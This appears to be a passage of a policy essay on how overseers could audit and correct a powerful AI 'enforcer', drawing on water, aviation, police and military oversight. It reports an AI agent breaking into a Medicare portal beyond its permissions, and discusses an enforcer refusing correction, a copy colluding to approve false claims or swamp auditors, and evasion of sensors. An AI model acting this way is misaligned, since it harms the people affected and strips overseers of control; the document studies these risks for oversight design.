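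In July 2025 the Independent Water Commission, a government-ordered review, said self-monitoring contributed significantly to public distrust of environmental regulation. It recommended more automatic measurement, public data, outside assurance and better-targeted inspections. Defra, the environment ministry, accepted this in January 2026. In *A new vision for water* (2026), it promises to replace self-monitoring with "Open Monitoring", which would publish wastewater data almost immediately. Even Water UK wants to scrap the old system, because nobody believes the companies' results even when they are accurate.

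The replacement is taking a while. In November 2026 the EFRA Committee, a committee of MPs, was still asking for "sufficient verification of data supplied by companies" (*Reforming the water sector*, 2026). On 2 December the Liberal Democrats, an opposition party, were still demanding the promised bill (*DEFRA Secretary should resign if Govt fails to deliver the Water Bill*).

Companies are due to install monitors in rivers above and below the points where sewage enters, so that anyone can compare the readings. Water UK, a trade body, says these monitors cover only some pollutants and are not precise enough to check ammonia against the legal limits. It has a reason to stress the weaknesses of new equipment, but if it is right, the agency will still need physical samples and should take more of them itself.

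### AI systems that only their developers can see

The Environment Agency knows where the sewage works are, but AI regulators may not know that a system exists. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) examines systems that a developer uses only within its own organisation, for example to write code or help design the next model. When a company sells a system, regulators can learn about it from users, researchers, journalists and competitors. Internal use produces none of this evidence, although internal systems often have fewer safeguards and more access to sensitive data.

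Kwon and Casper compared the rules in force or proposed in January 2026. California and New York required developers to send quarterly summaries about internal use, but not the test data behind them. A proposed federal law would have let regulators demand a developer's code and the model itself, but only if they already knew which company to ask. Kwon and Casper call this circular, since regulators need information to start an investigation but can only get it by investigating. American nuclear regulators avoid this problem by stationing inspectors at the plants with live access to monitoring data.

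The audits that Illinois will require from 2028 should help with verification, but auditors will still start with the developer's records, which may be incomplete. Verma, Padh and Thelisson (2025) report in *Can AI be Auditable?* that AI developers often treat documentation as time-consuming and optional, and may lack effective logs. An auditor can therefore miss a fault because it was never logged, even if nobody meant to conceal it.

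### How Australia learned of a breach

The breach of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, shows how long a government may wait for such information. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and text messages tabled in parliament. In June 2026, OpenAI used an internal agent, without the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. The agent failed to get non-public data from one government body, then broke into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

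OpenAI's security team had documented the incident by 12 August, after a review of billions of past training and evaluation runs. It emailed the agency that runs Medicare on 10 September, at an inbox for tip-offs from the public. Nobody at the agency noticed the email until the next afternoon, and the prime minister's office heard about the breach more than a week later.

| Period | Length |
|---|---|
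| From the breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | At most 54 days |
| From that record to the email | At least 29 days |
| From the email to the prime minister's office | 9 days |

Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*). In *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its response.

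Most proposals for faster disclosure would shorten only the second period. New York's law gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident after learning of it. A similar rule in Australia, if it had covered this breach, could have saved about 26 days, but it would not have shortened the 54 days before OpenAI recorded the incident.

The breach also left traces outside OpenAI. The agent had created a small test file on the Medicare server, so the government could in principle have discovered the intrusion in June, but independent data are useful only if someone examines them. Once the email arrived, government specialists confirmed for themselves that the portal had the weakness. OpenAI also said it had found no evidence of access to patients' records, but this was harder to check because much of the evidence about the agent's behaviour was in OpenAI's own logs.

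Overseers of an AI enforcer would usually be in a weaker position. If the enforcer exceeded its mandate in a laboratory where it owned the only cameras, they might have no outside server to examine.

### Boeing's engineers and the 737 MAX

Auditors can have all the data and still rely on the audited party to explain it. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies that new aircraft are safe, but it has too few engineers to do all the work, so it authorises manufacturers' employees to do much of it on its behalf. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider, and certification would be much slower without them.

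Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight-control software called MCAS, which could push the nose down without pilot input. It relied on a single sensor. Late in development, Boeing increased how far MCAS could move the tail each time, from 0.6 degrees to 2.5. Faulty sensor readings triggered it on two aircraft, which crashed in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people.

The inspector general of the US Department of Transportation investigated the certification in *Weaknesses in FAA's Certification and Delegation Processes Hindered Its Oversight* (2021). According to a summary by HSToday, the FAA did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. The report also found that Boeing's arrangements did not give employees doing certification work enough independence, and that FAA engineers struggled to combine their own certification work with overseeing Boeing's.

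The employees' lack of independence resembles regulatory capture, since an engineer who raises an expensive objection may worry about promotion. The FAA's poor understanding is a separate problem. Even if every Boeing engineer had been candid, the FAA would have needed people who could tell which assumptions to question. A regulator that delegates difficult work for years probably loses this expertise, because its own engineers get less practice.

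The FAA accepted all 14 of the inspector general's recommendations, but nearly two years after the second crash it was still short of engineers, according to Insurance Journal's *Federal Aviation Safety Oversight Remains Weak, Vulnerable, Says Watchdog* (2021). The inspector general was not sure that the FAA could spot the next serious problem at Boeing.

AI regulators delegate similar judgements today. Under the European Union's rules, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must reassess the risks when a model's capabilities change materially, but Kwon and Casper note that the developer decides which changes are material. A similar decision went wrong with MCAS, where the regulator needed to know that a system it had already heard about had become much more powerful. An AI enforcer that kept improving itself would make this decision necessary constantly. If its auditors had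 to ask the enforcer which upgrades were important enough to audit, the enforcer would decide what they covered.

### Using AI to audit AI

Auditors of advanced AI need AI tools because there is too much for people to read. OpenAI's review covered billions of runs. A person reading one run a minute, day and night, would need about 1,900 years to read one billion.

*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment led by researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. The researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden aim, exploiting flaws in the system that scored its answers. Four teams then tried to discover the aim. The three teams that could study the inside of the model and its training data succeeded. The fourth team could only put questions to the model, and failed. One failed team proves little, but the result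 fits the other evidence that access matters.

In *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents* (Bricken, Wang and colleagues, 2025), an AI auditor given the same kind of task found the hidden aim in 13 per cent of its investigations. Combining the findings of many parallel investigations raised the figure to 42 per cent. Today's AI auditors would probably do better, but the systems they audit have improved too. In both experiments, researchers had planted the fault and knew the right answer, whereas an auditor of a real enforcer would not know whether there was anything to find.

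The auditors also need somewhere to run their tools. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined 12 projects that evaluated AI in African settings and three joint exercises by government AI safety institutes. Kenya's institute designed tests for fraud and phishing in one of these exercises, but there is no record that it ran the models itself. Evaluators who designed their own tests but did not control the computers, funding or access to models were never more than partly independent. This is partly true by definition, because the paper counts the ability to run and continue an evaluation as part of independence. The definition is sensible for an enforcer's auditors, because if they ran their tests on the enforcer's data centres, the enforcer could read their questions in advance or cut off their computing power after a bad report.

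### When two checks miss the same faults

Overseers might hope to make up for an imperfect tool by adding a second one. As with several overseers, the benefit depends on whether both miss the same faults. Suppose an enforcer has 1,000 faults and the first tool misses 10 per cent of them. Then

faults that both tools miss = 100 × the share of those 100 that the second tool also misses.

If the second tool also misses 10 per cent of the faults, and its misses are independent of the first tool's, the two together miss only 10 of the 1,000 faults. If they always miss the same faults, they miss 100 together, and the second tool catches nothing that the first missed.

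| Second tool | Share of the first tool's misses that it also misses | Faults that get past both |
|---|---|---|
| Equally good, unrelated errors | 10% | 10 |
| Equally good, some shared errors | 50% | 50 |
| Equally good, identical errors | 100% | 100 |
| Weaker, unrelated errors | 40% | 40 |
| Much weaker, unrelated errors | 90% | 90 |

A weaker tool can therefore be a better second check than a stronger one. The fourth tool in the table misses four times as many faults overall as the second, but it catches more of the faults that the first tool misses.

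Overseers could plant faults to estimate how many errors the tools share, at least for familiar kinds of fault. If they planted 200 faults and the first tool missed 20, the second should miss about 2 of those 20 if its errors were unrelated, and about 10 if the tools were like those in the second row.

Current AI models share errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Two models that chose at random among three wrong answers would agree about a third of the time. This suggests that the models go wrong for similar reasons, but the figure can't go straight into the table because it doesn't measure how often both models are wrong together. Models from the same developer had more errors in common. The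 larger and more accurate models also made similar errors even when different companies had built them, so buying two excellent tools from two companies may not be enough to avoid shared errors.

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached a similar conclusion about capable models, and also found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own. An AI auditor with this bias would be most lenient towards the systems whose faults it was least able to detect.

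### A tool from the enforcer's own family

Auditors' most capable tool might well be a copy of the enforcer or another model by the same developer. Such a tool would probably share many of the enforcer's errors. If something in the training data led the enforcer to overestimate a threat, a copy used to check the estimate would make the same error. Neyman's variant of the night watchman uses separate systems to decide, verify and act, but the separation would help little if all three came from the same training run.

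An audit tool related to the enforcer might also approve false claims on purpose. If the enforcer sought surplus power, a copy of it might try to help it get that power. Planting faults to see whether the tool reports them would be a poor test if the tool could recognise which faults were planted, just as it would be for a human auditor who had seen the list of them.

Overseers should still use a copy of the enforcer to help with audits, because it would know the enforcer's methods and might find a flaw that no weaker tool could. If it reported that a particular log entry was false and pointed to the evidence, they could check that entry even if they didn't trust the tool. They should therefore investigate its accusations but give very little weight to its approval. They would also have to limit the number of accusations, because a tool acting to protect the enforcer could otherwise overwhelm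 them with trivial ones.

### What independence would cost

Separate sensors would help most with physical questions. Overseers could put electricity meters on the enforcer's data centres and use their own satellites to count its weapons. These instruments can be simple, but would then leave gaps. If every meter could read 2 per cent too low, the enforcer could hide the work of 2 data centres out of 100. Better sensors could reduce people's privacy, because a second network to check the enforcer's surveillance of laboratories would have to watch the laboratories too. Moving one set of sensors among 10 of the 100 districts each year would add about 10 per cent to the surveillance instead of doubling it. Overseers would also have to keep the sensors off any network that the enforcer could break into, and send people to collect the readings.

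A legal right of access would let auditors choose which records to read. In 2025 MPs recommended giving water regulators automatic access to companies' data, according to Envirotec's *Water sector needs root and branch reform says parliamentary committee* (2025). Automatic access matters because a company that answers requests one at a time can prepare each answer. The enforcer could continuously copy its records to storage that it cannot edit. But the founders would have to guard the copy extremely well, and it would still omit anything the enforcer never recorded. The auditors would also need AI tools to search the copy, because nobody could read it all.

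Those tools could include an older model, stored before the enforcer started work. The enforcer could not have tampered with it, provided the founders kept it on isolated computers. The old model might still share errors with the enforcer if both came from the same developer. It would also miss more faults as the enforcer improved. If the auditors' main tool misses 100 of the 1,000 faults, and the old model's errors are unrelated to the main tool's, an old model that misses 40 per cent of faults in the first year lets 40 of those 100 through. Once it misses 90 per cent, it lets 90 through and is hardly worth running.

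A new model, trained separately on different data, could keep up for longer, but the founders would have to pay for a second large development effort. Because accurate models tend to make similar errors, the founders might also have to choose unusual methods that make the new model less accurate. A worse problem is that a tool nearly as capable as the enforcer could become its rival, and Neyman's night watchman exists to control such rivals. If the enforcer allowed only tools well below its own level, it would be administering a policy that kept its auditors less capable than itself.

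Human experts would miss many faults, but possibly different ones from those the main tool misses. If engineers working without AI missed 60 per cent of faults, and their errors were unrelated to the tool's, they would cut the number of undetected faults from 100 to 60. Keeping such engineers is expensive even in ordinary regulation. The Independent Water Commission recommended exempting the new water regulator from public-sector pay controls so that it could recruit and keep good technical staff, and Defra plans to give it a chief engineer.

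An enforcer's auditors would also need a way to gain experience. An FAA engineer can get it at several aircraft makers, but only the enforcer's developers would have worked on anything like the enforcer. The founders could maintain a smaller system for auditors to train on and have them examine perhaps 5 of the 100 districts each year without AI help. Those audits would take longer and find less, and a government that relied on the enforcer for its defence would be tempted to cut them. But without these audits, nobody would know how much the auditors could still find on their own.

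## Enforcing a finding against the body that holds the force

Even honest auditors who find every fault can only report what they find. When a utility commission orders a water company to refund $10 million, the company pays because the commission can go to court, the court can have the money taken from the company's bank account, and the police will deal with anyone who gets in the way. After FirstEnergy's regulator failed, federal prosecutors could still charge the company. An AI enforcer's auditors may have no one stronger than the enforcer to call on.

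### A penalty that needs consent

In the deterrence condition, p × d × q × F ≥ g, the penalty F has so far been a number that the overseers could choose. But a party that weighs gains against losses will accept a penalty only if refusing would cost it more. Let R be the cost of refusing. Then

effective penalty = the smaller of F and R.

For a water company, R includes seized accounts, a lost licence and perhaps prison for its managers, so F is usually smaller than R. For an AI enforcer, R could be close to zero. The table uses the earlier example, with a gain of 400 and an official penalty of 2,000.

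| Cost of refusing (R) | Effective penalty | p × d × q needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 2,000 | 0.2 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 0.4 |
| 300 | 300 | Impossible |
| 0 | 0 | Impossible |

In the last two rows, the penalty is smaller than the gain, so even perfect audits can't deter the enforcer. When R is zero, the enforcer is penalized only if it consents.

States have the same problem, since nobody is above them either. Levinson (2011), in *Parchment and Politics*, asks why a popular president would obey a constitution that stands in the way of a war most people want. He cites Thomas Hobbes, who doubted in 1651 that any law could bind a sovereign, because "he that is bound to himselfe onely, is not bound". Lawyers usually answer that the courts enforce the constitution. Levinson replies that this doesn't explain why people with guns obey judges.

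Part of the explanation is that rulers depend on other people to use force. Dragu and Polborn (2021) study officials who know that a later government may punish them for carrying out illegal orders. Suppose a ruler values an illegal policy at 10 and a legal one at 6, provided officials put full effort into either. If fear of punishment halves their effort on the illegal policy, it is worth only 5, and the ruler does better by keeping to the law. However, the officials have to coordinate, so the same law may restrain some rulers but not others.

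Neither a state nor an AI enforcer has an authority above it, but a state can act only through thousands of people, who may deliberately delay. An AI enforcer that carries out its own decisions would get the full 10 from the illegal policy.

### Guardians who watch one another

The Roman poet Juvenal asked who would guard the guards. If the answer is a second set of guards, they need a third set, and so on. In his Nobel lecture, *But Who Will Guard the Guardians?*, the economist Leonid Hurwicz (2007) takes up this question and distinguishes the moves that the rules of a game allow from all the moves the players can actually make. Rules are successfully enforced if, counting every possible move, breaking them is less attractive than following them. The treaty that sets up an AI enforcer would list only the legal moves, but the enforcer could also make an illegal one, such as refusing a penalty.

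Hurwicz thought there were several ways to avoid an endless series of guards. In one, three guards form a circle. The first watches the treasure, the second watches the first, the third watches the second, and the first also watches the third. This works as long as watching a guard is enough to keep him honest.

An AI enforcer could remove that condition. If it replaces the first guard, with its auditors as the second and a court that supervises the auditors as the third, each guard still watches another. But the enforcer is able to disregard the auditors' reports, and the court can't ignore the enforcer. Several enforcers of similar strength might restore the balance, but they could fight each other.

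Voters can also end the series. If the police and the elected officials who supervise them are corrupt, voters can remove the officials, and their successors have a selfish reason to keep the police honest. Hurwicz also describes an agency whose staff took bribes and passed a share up to their supervisors, until senior judicial officials organised a sting operation that advanced their own careers. Both cases needed someone outside the corrupt group with the motive and power to act. People living under a faulty AI enforcer might no longer have that power, even if they had plenty of reason to use it.

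Some of his other remedies don't depend on anyone's power to punish. One is mechanical, like the spikes in a car park that slash the tyres of cars leaving by the wrong exit. Another relies on people he calls intervenors, whose ethics rule out corruption and who have enough power or respect to restrain others. A character in Plato's *Republic* calls it absurd that a guardian should need a guard, which assumes that every guardian is an intervenor. An AI enforcer would be an intervenor if its developers had succeeded in making it trustworthy, and its auditors would have to establish that they had.

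### Armies that accept punishment

The closest human parallel to an AI enforcer is an army, since an elected government commands people who could overthrow it. Feaver (2003), in *Armed servants*, treats the government as an employer and the army as an employee who may work or shirk, and holds that civilians have "the right to be wrong". *Agency Theory*, an assessment of Feaver's account for African democracies, explains that an army shirks whenever it pursues aims its civilian masters don't share, however hard it works at them. By this standard, an enforcer that prevented a war by a method its founders had forbidden would be shirking.

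Civilians can monitor an army by giving it narrow orders, by listening to journalists and rival services, or by carrying out regular audits, which Feaver calls police patrols. Because officers like to be left alone, civilians can also reward good behaviour with less intrusive monitoring. The overseers of an AI enforcer should be wary of copying this reward, because fewer audits would lower p, and an enforcer whose faults the auditors had missed would earn it as easily as one that had none.

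Economists who study employers and employees tend to assume that shirking is automatically punished once detected. Feaver dropped that assumption, so the officers in his model consider both the chance of getting caught and the chance that civilians will then dare to punish them. According to *Civilian Rumsfeld* (Owens, 2003), President Truman's dismissal of General Douglas MacArthur in 1951 shaped what officers expected throughout the Cold War. Truman was unpopular and MacArthur was a hero, so the dismissal showed that any officer could be fired. In the 1990s, officers thought President Clinton was unlikely to punish them, and they stalled and leaked to the press more often.

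*Toward a Theory of Civil–Military Punishment* (Bessner and Lorber, 2012) compares MacArthur's case with that of General Colin Powell, who helped to scuttle Clinton's plan to let gay people serve openly. The paper uses these two cases because there was little doubt about the insubordination in either, so detection was close to certain both times. The penalty still differed, since Truman dismissed MacArthur but Powell served out his term.

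MacArthur commanded a large army in Korea and Japan when Truman dismissed him, but he went home. In Feaver's view, the power to punish an army depends on "the willingness of the military to be punished". American officers accept that a president may dismiss a general, and MacArthur's troops obeyed his successor. An AI enforcer might not accept its overseers' right to punish it, and if a single system runs everything, there are no subordinates who could transfer their loyalty to a replacement.

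*Agency Theory* argues that outsiders can punish an army that doesn't accept civilian control. In 1998, a group of southern African states sent troops into Lesotho in response to a suspected coup. The African Union excluded Mauritania after a coup in 2005, but the exclusion did not reverse the coup. Lesotho's neighbours could intervene because they had armies, but by definition nobody has an army that could resist the AI enforcer.

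Governments also divide their forces to make it harder for coup plotters to coordinate. Albrecht and Eibl (2018) found this to be one of the more effective ways to prevent coups in the Middle East and North Africa, although the best strategy depended on whether senior or junior officers were behind the attempt. Dividing forces would do little to restrain a single AI system that controlled all the units, because the system would not need to coordinate with anyone.

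### Audits as a signal to act

Citizens can restrain a ruler without help from officials if enough of them act together. Weingast (1997), in *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, describes the defence of rights as a coordination problem in which each group has to decide whether to resist a breach without knowing whether others will join in. In his account, limits on a government last only if officials find it in their interest to respect them.

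Suppose an AI enforcer exceeds its mandate, and this lowers the payoff of each of two countries by 3. Resisting lowers a country's payoff by 1, and it reverses the breach only if both countries resist.

| | Loss to a country that resists | Loss to a country that gives in |
|---|---|---|
| The other country resists | 1 | 3 |
| The other country gives in | 4 | 3 |

If each country expects the other to resist, both resist and the enforcer gains nothing, but both give in if each expects the other to give in. A country should resist if it thinks there is at least a one in three chance that the other will.

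Audits could help by changing what countries expect of each other. If auditors told both governments about the breach in private, neither could be sure that the other knew. A public report removes that doubt. *Self-Enforcing Democracy* (Fearon 2011) makes a similar argument about elections. People disagree about how well a government is performing, but everyone can see when it cancels a scheduled election, so they can all treat the cancellation as the signal to protest. There is some evidence that reports by outsiders work in the same way. Protests after an election are more likely, and last longer, if international observers have criticised the vote.

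The report has to apply a standard that everyone understands. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) sets out a theory of law without a central enforcer, in which ordinary people punish offenders by refusing to cooperate with them. They can do this together only if some institution states clearly what deserves punishment, and its rules are stable and open and apply to everyone. Countries could unite behind a finding that the enforcer had entered a laboratory without a warrant, but probably not behind a finding that it had misjudged what counts as extortion in a trade dispute, because the country that benefited would reject it.

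Joint resistance might not work against an AI enforcer. If it failed even when both countries took part, each would lose 4 by resisting, whatever the other did, and 3 by giving in. No public report could then make resistance worthwhile. The enforcer might also make resistance harder to organise. In *Superintelligence and Law*, Kolt (2026) warns that AI systems able to detect and punish every minor offence could end civil disobedience.

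Most rulers need taxes, soldiers and clerks, which gives citizens another kind of power over them. The founders could try to keep their AI enforcer similarly dependent, for example by having many countries supply its electricity and spare parts. R would then be whatever the enforcer lost when enough of those countries stopped supplying it. This control would be weaker if the night watchman earned its own resources, as Neyman suggests it might. A country that withheld supplies would also weaken its own protection.

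### Monitors of American police departments

Auditors already examine some armed bodies. Since 1994 the US Justice Department has been able to sue police departments that routinely violate people's rights. Many of these cases end in a consent decree, a settlement that a federal judge can enforce. The judge usually appoints an independent monitor to check whether the department complies. The police could easily keep the monitor out of the building physically, but the judge could then fine the city or hold its officials in contempt of court.

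The studies suggest that monitoring can reduce the use of force. Li Sian Goh (2020) found about 29 per cent fewer deaths caused by police where a settlement included a court-appointed monitor. Federal intervention without a monitor had no clear effect. The Justice Department did not choose the cities at random, so other differences between them may explain part of the result.

The effect on crime is more worrying. Tanaya Devi and Roland Fryer (2020) studied the investigations that come before any settlement. Most were followed by slightly less crime. But where a widely publicised killing or injury by the police had prompted the investigation, crime rose sharply, with almost 900 additional homicides over two years in five cities. The most likely reason is that officers did less. In Chicago, recorded encounters between police and the public fell by almost 90 per cent in the month after the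 investigation was announced. Devi and Fryer can't fully separate the effect of the investigation from that of the public anger that led to it. But overseers who count only an enforcer's abuses could push it towards doing too little, so they would need to measure neglect as well.

Joshua Chanin (2015) found that police departments generally made the agreed reforms under federal supervision but had difficulty sustaining them after it ended. The founders of an AI enforcer shouldn't expect a few years of good audits to make later ones unnecessary.

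The supervision can also end because those in charge lose interest, even if the police defy no one. In May 2025 the Justice Department moved to drop its proposed consent decrees for Minneapolis and Louisville. It also closed investigations into several other police forces, including those in Phoenix and Memphis, and retracted its earlier findings against them. A judge dismissed the Minneapolis case within a week. But Minneapolis remained under a separate agreement with the state of Minnesota, which a state court can enforce. An AI enforcer's founders could likewise give more than one body the right to act on an audit.

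In 2011 a federal judge ordered the office of Joe Arpaio, the sheriff of Maricopa County, Arizona, to stop detaining people merely on suspicion of being in the country illegally, but his deputies continued for well over a year. The judge appointed a monitor and in 2016 found Arpaio in contempt. Voters removed him that November. Another judge convicted him of criminal contempt in 2017, but President Trump pardoned him before sentencing. Having armed deputies did not keep Arpaio in office, and he avoided punishment through a political ally.

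In all these cities, a court had authority over the police, and a federal government with far more force than any police department backed the court. The monitors' record therefore shows that outsiders can usefully audit an armed body when a stronger one is above it, but it provides little evidence about auditing an armed body that is the strongest of all.

### An enforcer built to accept correction

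If overseers can't effectively penalize an enforcer for refusing correction, they need one that accepts correction even when refusing carries no penalty. Researchers call this property corrigibility. A corrigible AI system accepts correction, modification or shutdown by those entitled to order it, even if it has reasons to resist.

Kolt describes a similar contrast in legal philosophy. The American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes advised people to think of the law as a bad man would, someone who cares only about what will happen to him if he breaks it. The British philosopher H. L. A. Hart replied, in effect, that a working legal system needs many people who treat its rules as standards to follow, whether or not anyone would punish them. The deterrence condition is about Holmes's bad man. Kolt doubts that penalties will work on AI systems more capable than people, because such systems may be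 impossible to disable and may not mind the penalties. He thinks Hart's approach could avoid this problem, but says nobody yet knows whether developers can build a system that sees itself as bound by law.

Rost considers three ways a highly capable system might come to accept limits it could overcome. It might truly value accepting them, but then its developers must already have solved the problem of giving it the right values. Its design might make the limits impossible to escape, like Hurwicz's tyre spikes, but nobody has demonstrated this for such a capable system. Or it might lack the ability to escape them, which contradicts the assumption that it is so capable. Rost leaves open a fourth possibility, that the system concludes for itself that keeping people's trust helps it govern well.

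The nearest historical example is the Roman dictator, whom the Senate could appoint in an emergency for at most six months. In 458 BC Cincinnatus became dictator, dealt with the military crisis in sixteen days and resigned. In Rost's account, this worked because a dictator was only somewhat more powerful than those around him, lived among people who expected him to step down, and would have suffered if he hadn't. An AI enforcer might have to give up power without any of that pressure.

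An objection to relying on corrigibility is that it makes audits depend on the property they were meant to verify. Auditors were supposed to give people a reason to trust the enforcer besides its good character, but their findings would take effect only if the enforcer accepted correction.

Years of good behaviour don't remove this circularity. Suppose the founders think there is a 90 per cent chance that the enforcer will accept every correction, and a 10 per cent chance that it will accept only minor ones. After it has accepted 100 minor corrections, their estimates should be unchanged, because both kinds of enforcer would have accepted all 100. The founders could tell which kind they have only by making an important correction, and by then it might be too late to act on the result.

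The objection is weaker before the enforcer has any force, because the founders can still refuse to switch it on without anyone's consent. Auditors who find evidence that it would resist correction can therefore still prevent the harm. Their tests can't show for certain how it will behave once it is in charge, and each major upgrade would raise the question again. The founders would therefore get more from their auditors by paying for very thorough examinations before the handover. They would also get more by handing over power in stages, with an audit before each stage that they could no longer reverse by force.

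Audits after the handover would also be useful if the enforcer does accept correction, since a corrigible system can still make mistakes that somebody has to notice. Suppose again that it is 90 per cent likely to be corrigible, and that auditors have a 20 per cent chance of finding and reporting a given fault within a year. The chance that someone fixes the fault within the year is then

0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18.

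Making the enforcer certain to accept correction would raise the chance that a fault is corrected only to 0.20, while doubling the auditors' chance of finding the fault would raise it to 0.36. For everyday faults, better auditing would therefore help more than further work on corrigibility. But better auditing does nothing in the 10 per cent of cases in which the enforcer refuses correction, and those probably include the worst disasters.

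A corrigible enforcer would also need someone to correct it. Under Neyman's consensus rule, five major powers that each had an independent 90 per cent chance of agreeing to a necessary repair would all agree only 59 per cent of the time. Requiring fewer votes would make it easier for a small group of governments to use the enforcer for their own purposes. An enforcer that accepted every order would not delay carrying out illegal ones, which would give the group an advantage that Dragu and Polborn's ruler lacked. The founders could let a minority of the governments suspend a disputed operation, but require all of them to agree before the enforcer gained any new power. The enforcer's auditors would then have to examine the orders it received as well as what it did.

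## Several enforcers, comparisons and fixed terms as substitutes for exit

Besides auditing a monopoly whose customers can't leave, a government can auction the right to run the monopoly for a fixed period, or set each local supplier's price by what similar suppliers elsewhere spend. It can also split the job between several bodies, which is closer to how constitutions restrain governments.

### Auctioning a monopoly

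In 1968 the economist Harold Demsetz pointed out that a market with room for only one supplier can still have many bidders for the job. His example was car licence plates. Suppose one factory can make all of a state's plates more cheaply than two. If the state gives the contract each year to whoever offers the lowest price per plate, and the bidders don't collude, the winner's price will be close to its costs without a commission having to set it.

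The state has to choose the company that offers drivers the lowest price, rather than the one that offers the state the highest payment. If a license plate costs $2 to make and a monopoly could charge $5, companies bidding for the right to charge $5 would give most of the profit to the state, but drivers would still pay $5.

Williamson objected in *Franchise Bidding for Natural Monopolies* (1976) that economists who disliked regulation had not asked which activities suit market methods and which need a regulator. He developed the argument in *The Economic Institutions of Capitalism* (1985). A factory that loses the licence plate contract can use its machines to stamp something else, but a cable television company that loses its franchise still owns wires under a city's streets, which are worth little to anyone except its successor. A second network would be wasteful, so the newcomer has to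 buy the old one. Suppose the old network cost $10 million, is half worn out and would fetch $1 million as scrap. The owner will ask for at least $5 million, the newcomer will offer $1 million, and there is no other buyer whose offer could settle the price. The owner may also have inflated the original cost by overpaying an affiliate for equipment.

Experience gives the incumbent another advantage. Its staff know the quirks of the network, and they are more likely to trust promises about their jobs from managers they already work for. If the incumbent can serve a household for $6 a month and a newcomer would need $7, the incumbent can win the second auction by bidding $6.99. So even if the first auction had many equal bidders, the second is more like a negotiation with one company. Officials may also be reluctant to replace a company they chose, because they would be admitting a mistake.

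### Oakland's cable franchise

Oakland, California, auctioned a cable franchise in 1970. The city spent ten months discussing the service with possible suppliers and community groups, then invited five applicants to bid a monthly price for System A, a basic service with 12 television channels and FM radio. The city left the price and most of the content of System B, an extended service, to be decided later.

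Focus Cable, a local company, bid $1.70. The next bid was $3.48, and TelePrompTer, the country's largest cable operator, bid $5.95. Focus had just lost the partner whose backing had qualified it to bid. Two weeks later, TelePrompTer offered to finance the whole project, and the two companies agreed that it could buy 80 per cent of Focus for $8,000.

The city awarded Focus the franchise in November 1970. The following March, it approved a price of $4.45 for System B one day after Focus asked for it. The auction had set the price of only the other service, but by late 1974 about 93 per cent of subscribers took both, at a combined price of $6.15.

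Construction ran late and costs rose. The city had the right to end the franchise after 30 days' notice and a public hearing, and to fine Focus $750 for each day of delay. But city staff feared that enforcing the contract would lead to a lawsuit, and thought other companies would offer less. They also opposed public ownership, partly for financial reasons. So the city settled in 1974. It let Focus install a simpler system, extended the deadline, and raised the price of an additional System A outlet from $0.34 to $1.70. Focus paid a fine of $36,000. The fine under the original terms would have been at least 20 times as large and might have bankrupted the company. Focus was thus able to use its advantage as the incumbent less than four years into a fifteen-year franchise, long before renewal.

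### How often cities replaced the incumbent

Williamson acknowledges that Oakland had more problems than usual. *Firm Behavior in Franchise Monopoly Markets* (Prager 1990) used a survey of local officials across the United States and found that companies broke some promises after winning a franchise, but not severely. Concern for their reputation seemed to restrain them. The officials may have wanted to defend companies their own governments had chosen, but the survey is better evidence than Oakland about the typical city.

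*Contestable Licensing* (Neeman and Orosel, 2004) cites a count of 3,516 decisions by cities in the 1980s on whether to renew a cable company's licence, of which only 7 removed the incumbent. The paper's model shows that the threat of replacement can be enough to keep service good, even if no company is ever replaced. In the model, a rival can bid for the licence at any time. Suppose a company that provides good service earns $10 million a year, while one that skimps earns $15 million but loses the licence after a year. At an interest rate of 10 per cent, the licence is worth $100 million to the good company and less than $14 million to the one that skimps. The good company can therefore outbid any rival that plans to skimp, so it keeps the licence.

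Cable companies faced a much weaker threat. A federal law of 1984 allowed a city to refuse renewal only if the company had violated its agreement and been given a chance to fix the problem. Cities also had a reason to leave incumbents alone, since, according to *Video Killed the Franchise Star* (2006), they could share in a cable company's monopoly profits by protecting it from competitors. An AI enforcer's founders might likewise protect it if it gave them favours that other countries didn't get.

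### A fixed term for an enforcer

Neyman's night watchman stays in place until the major powers agree to retire it. A fixed term with mandatory reauthorisation reverses that default. Suppose the enforcer's authority lapses after ten years unless enough of five powers vote to renew it. Suppose also that each power has a 50 per cent chance of voting against renewal if the enforcer has a serious fault, and a 5 per cent chance if it is sound.

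| Rule | Chance of removing a faulty enforcer | Chance of removing a sound one |
|---|---|---|
| Retire only if all five agree | 3% | Almost none |
| Renew if at least three agree | 50% | 0.1% |
| Renew if at least four agree | 81% | 2% |
| Renew only if all five agree | 97% | 23% |

Requiring four votes looks like a good compromise, although real governments would influence each other's votes, and any two of them could demand favours in return for renewal. The term should also be long enough for auditors to find and report faults. If they have a 20 per cent chance each year of finding and reporting a given fault, their chance of doing so is 67 per cent within five years and 89 per cent within ten.

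The renewal vote means little unless something can replace the enforcer. If the alternative is no enforcer, the powers may renew one that misses half the attacks. They could switch to a new version from the same developer, but it might have the same fault. A backup built by another developer would be a better replacement, provided it was nearly as capable as the current enforcer. Preventing such systems is one of the night watchman's main duties, so the founders would have to write an exemption into its mandate. They would also have to keep the backup switched off, on computers the current enforcer can't reach, and anyone who gained control of those computers could start a war between the two.

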